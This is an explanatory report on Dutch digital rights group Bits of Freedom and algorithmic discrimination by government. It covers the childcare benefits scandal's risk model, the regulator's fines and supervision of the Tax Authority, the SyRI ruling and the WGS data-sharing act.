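# Bits of Freedom on algorithmic discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

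## The benefits scandal, the risk model and Bits of Freedom

Bits of Freedom is a Dutch digital rights organisation focused on privacy and freedom of communication. It does research, lobbies, campaigns and takes legal action against companies and governments. Its *What we do* page lists an aim for 2025 to 2027 that the government stop discriminating against people, intentionally or not, through the data it processes about them. The organisation also wants the government to stop using profiling algorithms. These are used for risk profiling, which means selecting people for checks because their characteristics supposedly predict rule-breaking, without a concrete suspicion against them. Benaissa and Dallinga (2026) made that demand for the organisation in June 2026 in *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* ("The government must stop using profiling algorithms"). Amnesty International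 and Bits of Freedom repeated it in July in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), a letter to the new chair of the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Much of this campaign stems from the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Tax Authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the scandal, puts the state's share at up to 96% for low-income households and 33.3% for those with high incomes. The Tax Authority paid the money in advance and calculated the final entitlement afterwards, so families might have to repay some of it even if they had done nothing wrong.

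The benefits office paid first and checked later, which left the scheme open to abuse. From 2011, political choices pushed the office towards fighting fraud, and a criminal case reinforced that focus. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

Once officials began to check a family, a small mistake could cost it everything it had received. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the Tax Authority to stop the benefit and reclaim all earlier payments. The finance ministry confirmed in a letter to parliament of 8 December 2021 that, until October 2019, officials could reject a whole claim because a small part of the contribution was unpaid (Ministerie van Financiën,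 *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

Poorer parents often owed more because they had received more. The Tax Authority then made repayment harder for many of them. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters had received over €10,000 in a year or owed over €3,000 in total, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them without verifying either. These parents could not then repay in instalments. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

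The published numbers of victims have grown, but they don't all measure the same thing. In February 2021, Bits of Freedom wrote of more than 26,000 wrongly accused families in *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021), a guest article for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, of whom 19,000 had received compensation of at least €30,000. Coming forward did not confirm that a person had been wronged, and Amnesty International stated that nobody knew the exact total. The cabinet had resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice.

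### How the risk classification model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office used a self-learning model to decide which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. It used the same approach for rent benefit. Amnesty's 2021 account of this risk classification model relies largely on *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). After Amnesty published, the government released more details, some of which qualify that account.

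Staff built the model from examples of past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and from several dozen indicators on which the examples could be compared. The indicators included income, debts to the benefits office, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. The model then calculated which indicators were statistically linked to errors. For instance, if applicants who lived more than ten kilometres from their childcare had made more mistakes, living that far away could raise the score, even though nobody had first established that distance caused mistakes.

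Each month, before the benefits went out, the model read in all the draft decisions and gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. In its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 26 November 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën gave the average score as 0.05 and said that over 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

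The applications with the highest scores went to officials for manual review, but accounts differ on how many. A Tax Authority employee told the Data Protection Authority that it was the top 100, while the ministry wrote that the number depended on how much time staff had. The ministry later counted about 26,000 childcare reviews for 2014 to 2019, an average of more than 350 a month, which fits a varying number better than a fixed 100.

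The official who opened the file did not know why the model had selected it and, by the ministry's account, did not see the score either. The official checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something was wrong. Amnesty says that payments were suspended as soon as an application was selected. According to the more specific November letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, new applicants waited one month and sometimes several for their first payment, while existing recipients kept their old amount but did not yet get the increase they had asked for. The model selected who would face a review in which a trivial error could lead to full repayment, but it did not determine whether anyone had committed fraud.

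One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Anyone with a Dutch passport counted as a "yes", even if they held a second nationality. A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The ministry said it included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud case and because, in staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. In August 2021 the government argued to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them partly on nationality. Amnesty was plainly right, because three months later the ministry itself wrote that a "no" increased the risk score.

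The model also kept learning from manual reviews, whose results served as new examples of correct and incorrect applications and changed the weights of its indicators.

### Other routes to an accusation

The model was one way of selecting claims for manual review. Officials also checked unusually high claims, and they reviewed every application or change submitted by people on a watchlist, often for years. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

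In the group investigations, a special team looked into organised fraud, usually starting from a suspected childcare provider, and the benefits office could then review the parents who used that provider. Nationality played a part here too. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to use a database query to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In its December letter, the Ministerie van Financiën says that the group investigations did not use the model. This is true of how they began but incomplete, because a screening team added the model's risk scores to its files on suspected fraud.

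### How checks can create the appearance of risk

A model trained on past checks may pick up a pattern in who was checked instead of a pattern in who made errors. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are not Dutch, and 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make an error. The model sends 250 applications from each group to officials, who find errors in 10% of each set.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
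|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Applicants with an error | 100 | 900 |
| Applicants checked | 250 (25%) | 250 (2.8%) |
| Errors found | 25 | 25 |
| Errors found per applicant | 2.5% | 0.28% |
| Errors found per check | 10% | 10% |

Non-Dutch people now look nine times as risky as Dutch people when the results are counted per applicant, but equally risky when they are counted per check, which matches their actual risk. The checks also included 225 non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order. They make up more than a fifth of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 2.5% for Dutch applicants.

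A feedback loop begins when the office uses the misleading count to plan its next round of checks. Suppose it divides the next 500 checks nine to one, in line with the apparent risk. It finds 45 errors among the 450 non-Dutch applicants it checks and 5 among the 50 Dutch applicants. Judged by errors found per applicant, the non-Dutch now look 81 times as risky, though nobody's behaviour has changed.

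The starting conditions for a runaway loop existed at the Tax Authority. Staff trained the first version of the model partly on cases from a forerunner of the office's fraud register, and reviews of people on the watchlist supplied later examples. The reviews were also an imperfect measure of error, since the office sometimes cut a benefit wrongly after failing to record documents that a parent had sent in. But the model learned from both correct and incorrect applications that had been checked, which is closer to counting errors per check, and staff also fed it some randomly chosen cases. According to the ministry, the nationality indicator lost weight as examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents accumulated, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted errors. The record therefore suggests that there was no runaway loop for at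 least that indicator.

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government sent to parliament in April 2022, shows that the risk model heavily over-selected recipients without Dutch nationality. In the childcare scheme, they made up 21% of the selected group but 4% of all recipients. This implies that a non-Dutch recipient was roughly six times as likely as a Dutch one to be selected for a check. The figures do not show how often each group had made mistakes. Data for 2013 were missing, and those for 2014 included only totals.

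Bits of Freedom argues in *Artificial intelligence* that statistics record what happened but not why. If certain migrant groups appear more often in crime figures, the figures don't show whether ethnic profiling by the police is part of the reason. The invented example illustrates this objection with numbers.

### Proxies, and direct and indirect discrimination

Deleting nationality from a model does not prevent indirect selection by nationality, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected one, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity. In the risk classification model, a fairly obvious proxy was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that Dutch authorities use. According to an internal document, this feature was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. The median age of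 the number was 2 years among the parents the model selected and 28 years among all recipients.

Figures from 2019 show that removing the nationality indicator changed little. The benefits office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores for one month of that year, after staff had removed the indicator. Of those applicants, 21.2% had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Among the same high scorers, 82.3% had a family income below €20,000, against 7.3% of other applicants, and 86.9% had no partner, against 14%. The model still singled out many of the same people without using their nationality.

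The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse, without justification, because of a protected characteristic such as nationality. Indirect discrimination occurs when a criterion that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Using "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a criterion may be direct discrimination, and the Data Protection Authority did find it discriminatory. Using the age of a service number or a low income may be indirect discrimination.

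Both definitions depend on justification, so a skewed outcome alone does not prove discrimination. The Tax Authority could legitimately use nationality elsewhere, because a foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model did not check residence. For income, the ministry's partial explanation was that poor families receive the largest benefits and so may face the largest repayments. But it conceded in its November letter that it could not rule out bias in how the model worked. The problem is wider than this system. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, warned that the variables chosen for profiles easily lead to direct or indirect discrimination, and that the same groups are repeatedly profiled.

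### Who was responsible

The cabinet resigned two months before a general election, and politicians agreed that much had gone wrong within "the system". Bits of Freedom objected to that phrase in its February 2021 article for EDRi, which also called for a ban on discriminatory algorithms. It argued that a system does not run by itself. People had programmed this one and chosen the discriminating identifiers, and their choices reflected political and policy decisions. Many saw the resignation as a symbolic gesture, and Bits of Freedom wanted accountability.

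The documents that came out later that year support most of this. Data analysts and enforcement staff drew on past experience to choose the candidate indicators for the model. Officials applied the repayment rules strictly. According to Amnesty International, the Tax Authority also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This requirement rewarded large recoveries whether or not the accusations were right.

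The article needs correcting where it links dual nationality to the risk model. It reported the Tax Authority's admission that dual nationality had served as a marker for likely fraud, then went straight on to the self-learning algorithms. But the model counted dual nationals as Dutch. Officials asked for second nationalities in their queries about suspected organised fraud, so more of the responsibility lies with people than the article suggested.

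OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, an outside commentary, observed that the same parties went on governing under the same prime minister after the resignation. Parents who asked how officials had reached the decisions against them received files with page after page blacked out. Bits of Freedom holds that people have a right to know the basis for decisions that affect them. In the benefits scandal, even the official reviewing a file did not know why the risk model had selected it.

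## What the regulator and parliament found, and how Bits of Freedom responded

Official bodies criticised the benefits office well before any of them found that it had discriminated. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called its approach disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out and overstepped the limits of enforcement. The Data Protection Authority examined the narrower legal question of whether the office was allowed to use applicants' nationality as it did, and published its answer in July 2020 as *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

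### The investigation of nationality data

The investigation began in April 2017 with a tip that staff kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in spreadsheets and probably used nationality to choose whom to check. In July 2017, the Tax Authority told the regulator that it had no data on second nationalities and did not single out applicants for extra checks by nationality. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete.

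By then the regulator had good reason not to rely on written answers alone. Its investigators visited the office in April 2019 and again in January 2020, examined its computer systems, and took statements from the director and from current and former staff. They also sent the office four written demands for information and documents, and obtained material from the government's audit service.

The first of the regulator's two tests was lawfulness. A public body may process personal data only if it needs them for its public task and could not reach the same goal less intrusively. The benefits office failed this test in three ways. It stored the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. It used nationality for an indicator in the risk classification model, although less intrusive processing was possible. It also used nationality to look for organised fraud and could not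 show why this was necessary.

The second test was fairness, which rules out discrimination. The regulator objected only to the model and the fraud searches on this test. Both involved treating people differently based on nationality, and the regulator saw no reasonable and proportionate relationship between that treatment and its purpose. It found the storage of second nationalities unlawful but did not call it discriminatory.

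Officials used second nationalities in the fraud searches, not in the model, but press reports blurred this distinction. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the office still had second nationalities on record for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit.

The regulator examined only childcare benefit, so its findings do not cover rent benefit, healthcare benefit or the supplementary child benefit. The findings concern the use of a criterion. They do not establish how many parents were checked because of it, and the legal conclusion does not depend on that number.

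### The two fines

The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these violations. Its decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), is dated 25 November 2021 and became public in December. It covers conduct from 2016 onwards: the storage of second nationalities until June 2020, the indicator in the model until October 2018 and the fraud searches until February 2019.

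The minister had accepted the conclusions and did not dispute the facts. He said the extra checks on applicants without Dutch nationality should never have happened. According to Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, the regulator considered the breach so severe that it set aside its usual policy for calculating fines.

In April 2022, the regulator issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a register in which the Tax Authority recorded indications of fraud. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) put the number of people on it at 270,000. Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair at the time, said the Tax Authority had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years.

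The regulator found that the register had no statutory basis, that many entries were incorrect and that the Tax Authority had not protected the data properly. The authority had also failed to involve its own privacy supervisor early on, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*. DutchNews (2022) reported that the fine was larger than the first because the register covered more than benefits and therefore more people.

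### What parliament found

A parliamentary committee examined political and official responsibility. It questioned ministers and officials in public and under oath, and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The committee found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) points out that the advisory committee on benefits had already written about institutional bias in November 2019.

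In February 2024 a parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It concluded that risk-based checks had violated people's privacy and their right to equal treatment. This finding was broader than the regulator's 2020 report, which dealt with one benefit and one characteristic.

Neither committee could impose a fine or decide a parent's case. Their reports are most useful as evidence of how officials and politicians behaved. The government's own analysis of how the model over-selected non-Dutch recipients is more direct evidence of who was selected.

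### What Bits of Freedom wanted from the regulator

By 2023 the regulator had set up a directorate to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, and it asked Bits of Freedom about its concerns. In a paper of 22 June 2023, Bits of Freedom replied that the directorate could hardly count as a supervisor of algorithms, because it coordinated the work of others, had no additional powers, and was not a place where citizens could take questions or complaints.

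The paper contained three demands. People affected by algorithms should have a supervisor they can approach. The regulator should enforce transparency and explanations, so that someone can check whether a system is lawful. It should also supervise actively and fine organisations that cannot show they obey the law.

Bits of Freedom based the last demand on its view that some organisations knowingly break the rules. It pointed to the Tax Authority, which chose to add nationality to its model, and the foreign ministry, which ignored its own data protection officer's criticism of an algorithm for visa applications. Such organisations gain from the risks they take while citizens bear the damage, so the organisations have little reason to stop unless they face consequences.

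The paper went too far in suggesting that organisations seem to get away with this, since the regulator had by then fined the Tax Authority twice. But both fines came after the damage, and the regulator imposed the first fine two years after the office had stopped using the risk model. Bits of Freedom asked for supervision that would catch such a system earlier.

### Five years of closer supervision

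In April 2024 the regulator placed the Tax Authority under closer supervision for an expected five years. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Specifiek toezichtarrangement Belastingdienst* (2024) gives the reasons. Repeated investigations had shown that the Tax Authority did not comply with the GDPR. Besides the two fines, the regulator had banned it in 2018 from using citizen service numbers in VAT numbers. In 2023 it also emerged that the Tax Authority had collected taxpayers' data on a large scale until 2021 in a database called RAM, probably without a legal basis.

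Under the arrangement, the regulator investigates and can still take enforcement action, but it also gives advice and presentations and organises round tables. The finance ministry pays €2 million a year for this over five years, a total of €10 million, which is more than the two fines combined. The regulator hoped that guidance would bring lasting improvement where separate investigations had not.

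### The letter about a hundred tax algorithms

In March 2025 the regulator asked the Tax Authority about its selection instruments, the procedures that pick out tax returns or requests for a closer look. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025) reports that more than 100 were in use, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. Nearly three quarters belonged to the departments for private individuals and for small and medium-sized businesses. Only a few had used machine learning to set or weigh their criteria.

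| Subject | The Tax Authority's answers |
|---|---|
| Basis for the selection criteria | General experience: 40%; scientific or legal grounds: almost 30%; not recorded: almost 15%; statistical analysis: under 10%; other: just over 10% |
| Human involvement | Yes: over 75%; no: almost 15%; otherwise unknown |
| Protected characteristics, such as age, sex or nationality | Used in over 20% |
| Data protection impact assessment | Carried out for under 10% |
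| Test for bias | Carried out for very few |
| Human rights impact assessment | Carried out for none |

These are the Tax Authority's own answers, and its departments seem to have interpreted some questions differently. For example, criteria chosen by a team of experts sometimes counted as "general experience" and sometimes as "scientific or legal grounds", so the share based on experience is approximate. The use of a protected characteristic is also not always suspect, because tax rules may themselves contain an age limit.

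In its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens seriously questioned whether the Tax Authority was meeting the conditions for risk selection that the regulator had set out in its 2024 advice. The regulator had "serious concerns" about whether the Tax Authority could demonstrate an objective justification for its criteria, and it urgently requested a plan by 1 December to test all the instruments. It did not declare any particular instrument unlawful or discriminatory.

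Bits of Freedom used stronger words in October 2025. Its *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) opens with a headline in which the investigative news site Follow the Money reported that the regulator had said more than 50 of the algorithms were illegal. Bits of Freedom then wrote that the investigation had found half of the algorithms to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory, and concluded that the method was unlawful. The Dutch summary on its *privacyverordening* page also has "discriminerend", so the word "discriminatory" is not a translation error.

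Two statements in the annex help to explain this reading. The regulator wrote that criteria based on "experience" are not demonstrably substantiated and objectively justified, and that any processing which makes a distinction that cannot be objectively justified is discriminatory and therefore unlawful. More than half of the instruments rested on experience or had no recorded basis, so it may seem that more than half were discriminatory.

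A distinction that nobody has justified on paper may still be justifiable. For example, staff may have drawn on experience to introduce an instrument that compares a tax return with figures from the taxpayer's employer or bank. The Tax Authority may have no document defending the rule, but the regulator thought the authority could normally justify such a comparison. Other rules may be harder to defend. The regulator warned of instruments that might repeatedly single out chronically ill or disabled people because they have both high care costs and a low income.

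Calling the instruments "unlawful" is easier to defend than calling them "discriminatory", because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Missing documentation can therefore itself be a violation. The regulator also noted that this kind of profiling generally requires an impact assessment, and the Tax Authority had seldom done one. Bits of Freedom could fairly have written that the Tax Authority had failed to show that half of its instruments were lawful.

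Missing records can also make discrimination impossible to establish later. The Tax Authority found fourteen spreadsheets, connected with the RAM database, that selected people partly by nationality. In July 2025 the Ministry of Finance stressed that discriminatory processing had not necessarily affected taxpayers, and promised to investigate. After investigating, it reported that using nationality might have been valid, but that nobody could now establish with certainty whether there had been a strong enough reason for it.

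### The Tax Authority's reply

The state secretary for finance replied on 10 September 2025 in Ministerie van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). He wrote that the available information made it impossible to establish whether the Tax Authority complied with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. This wording is milder than the regulator's. The reply mentions that evidence for the criteria was lacking but omits that this affected more than half of the instruments, although the regulator's letter accompanied the reply.

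The state secretary defended the instruments as essential for handling large numbers of returns quickly and preventing errors. For instance, people who deduct home financing costs for the first time often make mistakes, and automatic selection can catch these before an incorrect tax assessment goes out. He agreed that the Tax Authority had to test its instruments for discriminatory outcomes. He wrote that it had begun to measure bias and was preparing instructions for reviewing all existing selection rules.

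Bits of Freedom reported that the Tax Authority considered the charge of illegality exaggerated. Bits of Freedom was also angry at the regulator, which had asked for a plan and acknowledged, "almost apologetically", that this was an extensive task. The Tax Authority should have done this work before it used the algorithms, since the regulator's own standard requires public bodies to justify their selection criteria in advance.

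The word "consultant" also has some basis. An internal memo, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), shows that the ministry welcomed the chance to draw up the plan with the regulator's guidance. The regulator would then assess that plan. But the regulator would have had to establish a specific violation before imposing a fine, and a survey of a hundred instruments was only a first step towards that.

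### The Big Brother Award

Bits of Freedom nominated the Tax Authority for its Big Brother Awards, which go to the worst privacy offenders in the Netherlands. *Nominaties Big Brother Awards 2025* (2026) described the problem more precisely than the organization had in October. It still said that half of about a hundred algorithms broke the rules, but it attributed this to missing impact assessments and documentation, and referred to a risk of discrimination. Bits of Freedom wanted the regulator to stop acting as a consultant and punish the Tax Authority if it broke the law.

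The nomination also warned that people might miss out on benefits or have to repay them. The regulator's letter offers little direct support for this, because the regulator counted instruments in the tax departments and the fiscal investigation service but none in the benefits office.

Bits of Freedom chose the nominees for the expert prize, but a separate jury picked the winner. Its four members were a lawyer, an activist and author, a law student and a co-founder of the feminist group Dolle Mina. In February 2026 they chose the Tax Authority because, according to Bits of Freedom's *Expertprijs Big Brother Awards 2025*, it had not learned from the benefits scandal and was still using unlawful algorithms. The jury said the regulator had labelled half of the algorithms "possibly discriminatory" and hence unlawful.

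The jury called this institutional racism and said that the algorithms demonstrably pick out people without a migration background less often. The figures from the benefits scandal suggest this was true of the risk classification model, but they cannot establish it for the current tax instruments. The Tax Authority had tested very few of these for bias, which is a serious failing but also leaves the jury without evidence for its claim about them.

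### What has happened since

The Tax Authority delivered its plan on time. On 23 February 2026, three days after the awards ceremony, the regulator judged the plan a solid basis for preventing discrimination, provided that the Tax Authority carried it out (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The Tax Authority intends to finish testing the instruments with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to repair any defects afterwards. The regulator warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

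The work was still at an early stage. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the Tax Authority could not yet explain why it had prioritised some instruments over others, and it still had to recruit people for the tests. The regulator demanded monthly progress reports and planned to check completed tests itself. It also announced a project, expected to start in the second half of 2026, on how the Tax Authority informs people about the instruments. This comes close to the transparency Bits of Freedom asked for in 2023.

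A different case gives more support to the complaint about leniency. In June 2026 the state secretary reported, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2026), that the regulator had found the use of citizen service numbers in payment references and claim numbers in breach of the GDPR. The Tax Authority agreed, but will not remove them from all claim numbers until 2032. The regulator accepted this timetable, partly because it considered automated selection a greater risk to citizens and gave it higher priority.

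On 31 July 2026 Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom wrote to the regulator's new chair, Geert Potjewijd, that the time for raising awareness was over. They argued that organisations know their legal obligations but refuse to change their policies and practice. They hoped the regulator would put more effort into enforcement under his leadership, and invited him to talk with them.

For the Tax Authority, this diagnosis is only partly right. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, interviewed 32 people there and reported in *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (March 2026) that staff had many questions about how to apply the GDPR to their work. The privacy advisers had no central place to look up earlier legal advice, and many staff did not know who had the final say when advisers disagreed. Some staff evidently do need guidance, but the GDPR had applied for almost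 eight years by then, and the regulator had already urged the Tax Authority in December 2024 to clarify who was responsible for what.

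## Court rulings and audits of other Dutch systems

Another government profiling system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), linked government data to flag possible welfare and tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, months before the Data Protection Authority published its findings on childcare benefits, the Hague District Court found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court did not decide whether SyRI discriminated.

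### How SyRI produced a risk report

Municipalities, the Tax Authority, the immigration service and several social security bodies could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a joint project. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance status. The Hague District Court remarked in its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), that it was hard to imagine any type of personal data SyRI could not process.

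The Inlichtingenbureau, an agency, first merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It then compared the coded data with a risk model, a fixed set of indicators. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and an unlikely indicator could add more than a common one. One example from the parliamentary papers was a welfare recipient who had registered a bank account containing assets with the Tax Authority, but whose municipality did not know about it.

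Anyone who scored below a threshold dropped out. The agency decoded the remaining records and sent them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who decided which people were worth investigating. The minister then issued a risk report on each of them, which could stay in a register for up to two years. The police and prosecutors could also request the report, and nobody had to tell the person it existed.

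Bits of Freedom was not a party to the case against SyRI. The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, Privacy First, an organisation of independent psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court declared the claims of the client council and the two writers inadmissible, so the ruling rests on the claims of the other four claimants.

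### What the court decided

The judges accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that combating benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology for it. They also held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The legislation failed because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise adjust their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The judges were willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but they could not verify the state's description, and the law left room for more advanced methods.

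The court also objected to the amount of data. Each participating body judged for itself whether a project needed its own files, and no independent party reviewed the combined files beforehand. Taking these defects together, the court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the four organisations and the people they represented.

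The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that closer checks there would find more irregularities and so confirm the districts' bad reputation. The same feedback loop could arise in the childcare model. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with a low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the model was secret, they could not assess whether the safeguards sufficiently neutralised that risk. They added that targeting problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

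The court left several other questions open, including whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the GDPR and whether it involved prohibited automated decisions. It refused to order the state to publish the risk models or to destroy all the data it had collected.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the ruling. Privacy First wrote that the government had to immediately stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, but the court left in place the general provision that lets public bodies exchange data against fraud. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for Bits of Freedom, cited SyRI as one of the cases showing that algorithms can lead to bias, discrimination and arbitrariness. The judgment supports only the claim that there was a risk of discrimination. It is much stronger evidence for the organisation's argument about secrecy, because the secrecy prevented even a court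 from finding out whether the system discriminated.

### The WGS, or "Super SyRI"

The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal the SyRI ruling. Less than a week later it sent parliament the bill for the WGS, the act on data processing by partnerships of public and private bodies. The coalition that had defeated SyRI said in a letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), that the new partnerships had even fewer legal limits.

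The act gives four existing partnerships a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data:

- the Financial Expertise Centre (FEC), which deals with threats to the integrity of the financial system;
- iCOV, which traces criminal and unexplained wealth;
- the regional information and expertise centres (RIECs), which work against organised crime;
- the Care and Safety Houses (ZVHs), which handle complex problems involving both care and crime.

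The partnerships may share their results with participants and, under certain conditions, with others. The law also allows automated analysis, although the government told parliament in 2020 that the Care and Safety Houses did not carry it out.

The coalition compared the bill with the benefits scandal in Privacy First's *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), a letter to the Senate. Partners could exchange suspicions, signals and blacklists as well as facts, and a single partner could block a person's access to the information. The partners could then coordinate their enforcement powers against that person without involving a criminal court. The coalition argued that this would legitimise the practices that preceded the benefits scandal and the scandal over the Tax Authority's fraud register.

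The WGS resembles the fraud register more closely than the risk classification model. The register also turned unverified signals into records that could keep affecting people. The WGS does not require partnerships to build anything like the model.

Bits of Freedom did not sign either of these letters but published its own criticism. In the opening, which appears in Ground News' *The Data Processing Collaboration Act (Wgs) Gives Rise to Major Concerns* (2025), it called the act another example of government agencies that seem more interested in using data against citizens than for their benefit. The coalition made the more detailed comparison with the benefits scandal.

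In Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2020), the government told parliament, in reply to its questions, that the bill largely codified what the partnerships were already doing. It also said that the bill strengthened the safeguards, which included regular privacy audits, partly in response to the SyRI ruling. The government saw no need for a judge to review the data processing at intermediate stages, because the audits and the privacy regulator would provide supervision.

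In 2019 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended that the government not submit the original bill unchanged, because it left too many essential matters to later decrees. The government then wrote the four partnerships into the bill, and the House of Representatives added further safeguards. Partnerships must explain the patterns and indicators behind their automated analyses to the public, and they may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check.

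The Council of State (Raad van State, 2021) considered the amended bill an important improvement because the partnerships were processing data without a statutory basis. It still warned that the safeguards could reduce the risk of discrimination only "in theory". Every choice of data, target and algorithm could introduce unequal treatment, and preventing it would depend heavily on the staff's expertise and their freedom to depart from an algorithm's result. The Council also recommended involving interest groups in the design.

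The Data Protection Authority was less reassured and, according to Privacy First, advised the Senate in November 2021 to reject the bill, warning of "Kafkaesque conditions for large numbers of people". The coalition did not trust the professional practice on which the Council relied, because officials in the same kinds of organisations had kept the secret blacklists.

The Senate nevertheless passed the bill in June 2024. Another act, published in Staatsblad (2024), the official gazette, lets the government create new partnerships by decree only in cases that cannot wait for a law, and requires it to follow up with a bill. The coalition feared that the government would then ask parliament to approve an established practice, as had happened with SyRI. There is some support for this fear in the court's history of SyRI, which says officials used the system or its forerunners in 22 projects between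 2008 and 2014, mostly before it had its own legal basis.

ICTRecht's *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) mean* confirms that the WGS has been in force since 1 March 2025. The SyRI judgment does not automatically make the WGS unlawful, since the act requires the kind of public explanation that SyRI lacked. A court would have to consider whether the partnerships' explanations are good enough in practice.

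### The municipal audit of 2022

Municipalities run many systems of their own. In NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021), Anton Ekker, the lawyer who won the SyRI case, said there was no clear picture of what municipalities were doing. He doubted whether they had enough expertise and said they depended on outside IT suppliers.

In *De staat van privacy bij gemeenten*, written for Bits of Freedom, Benaissa (2022) asked whether municipalities had their personal data in order. She chose the ten largest: Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Groningen, Tilburg, Almere, Breda and Nijmegen. Together they processed the data of about 3.8 million people. They also did work for smaller municipalities and set an example for them.

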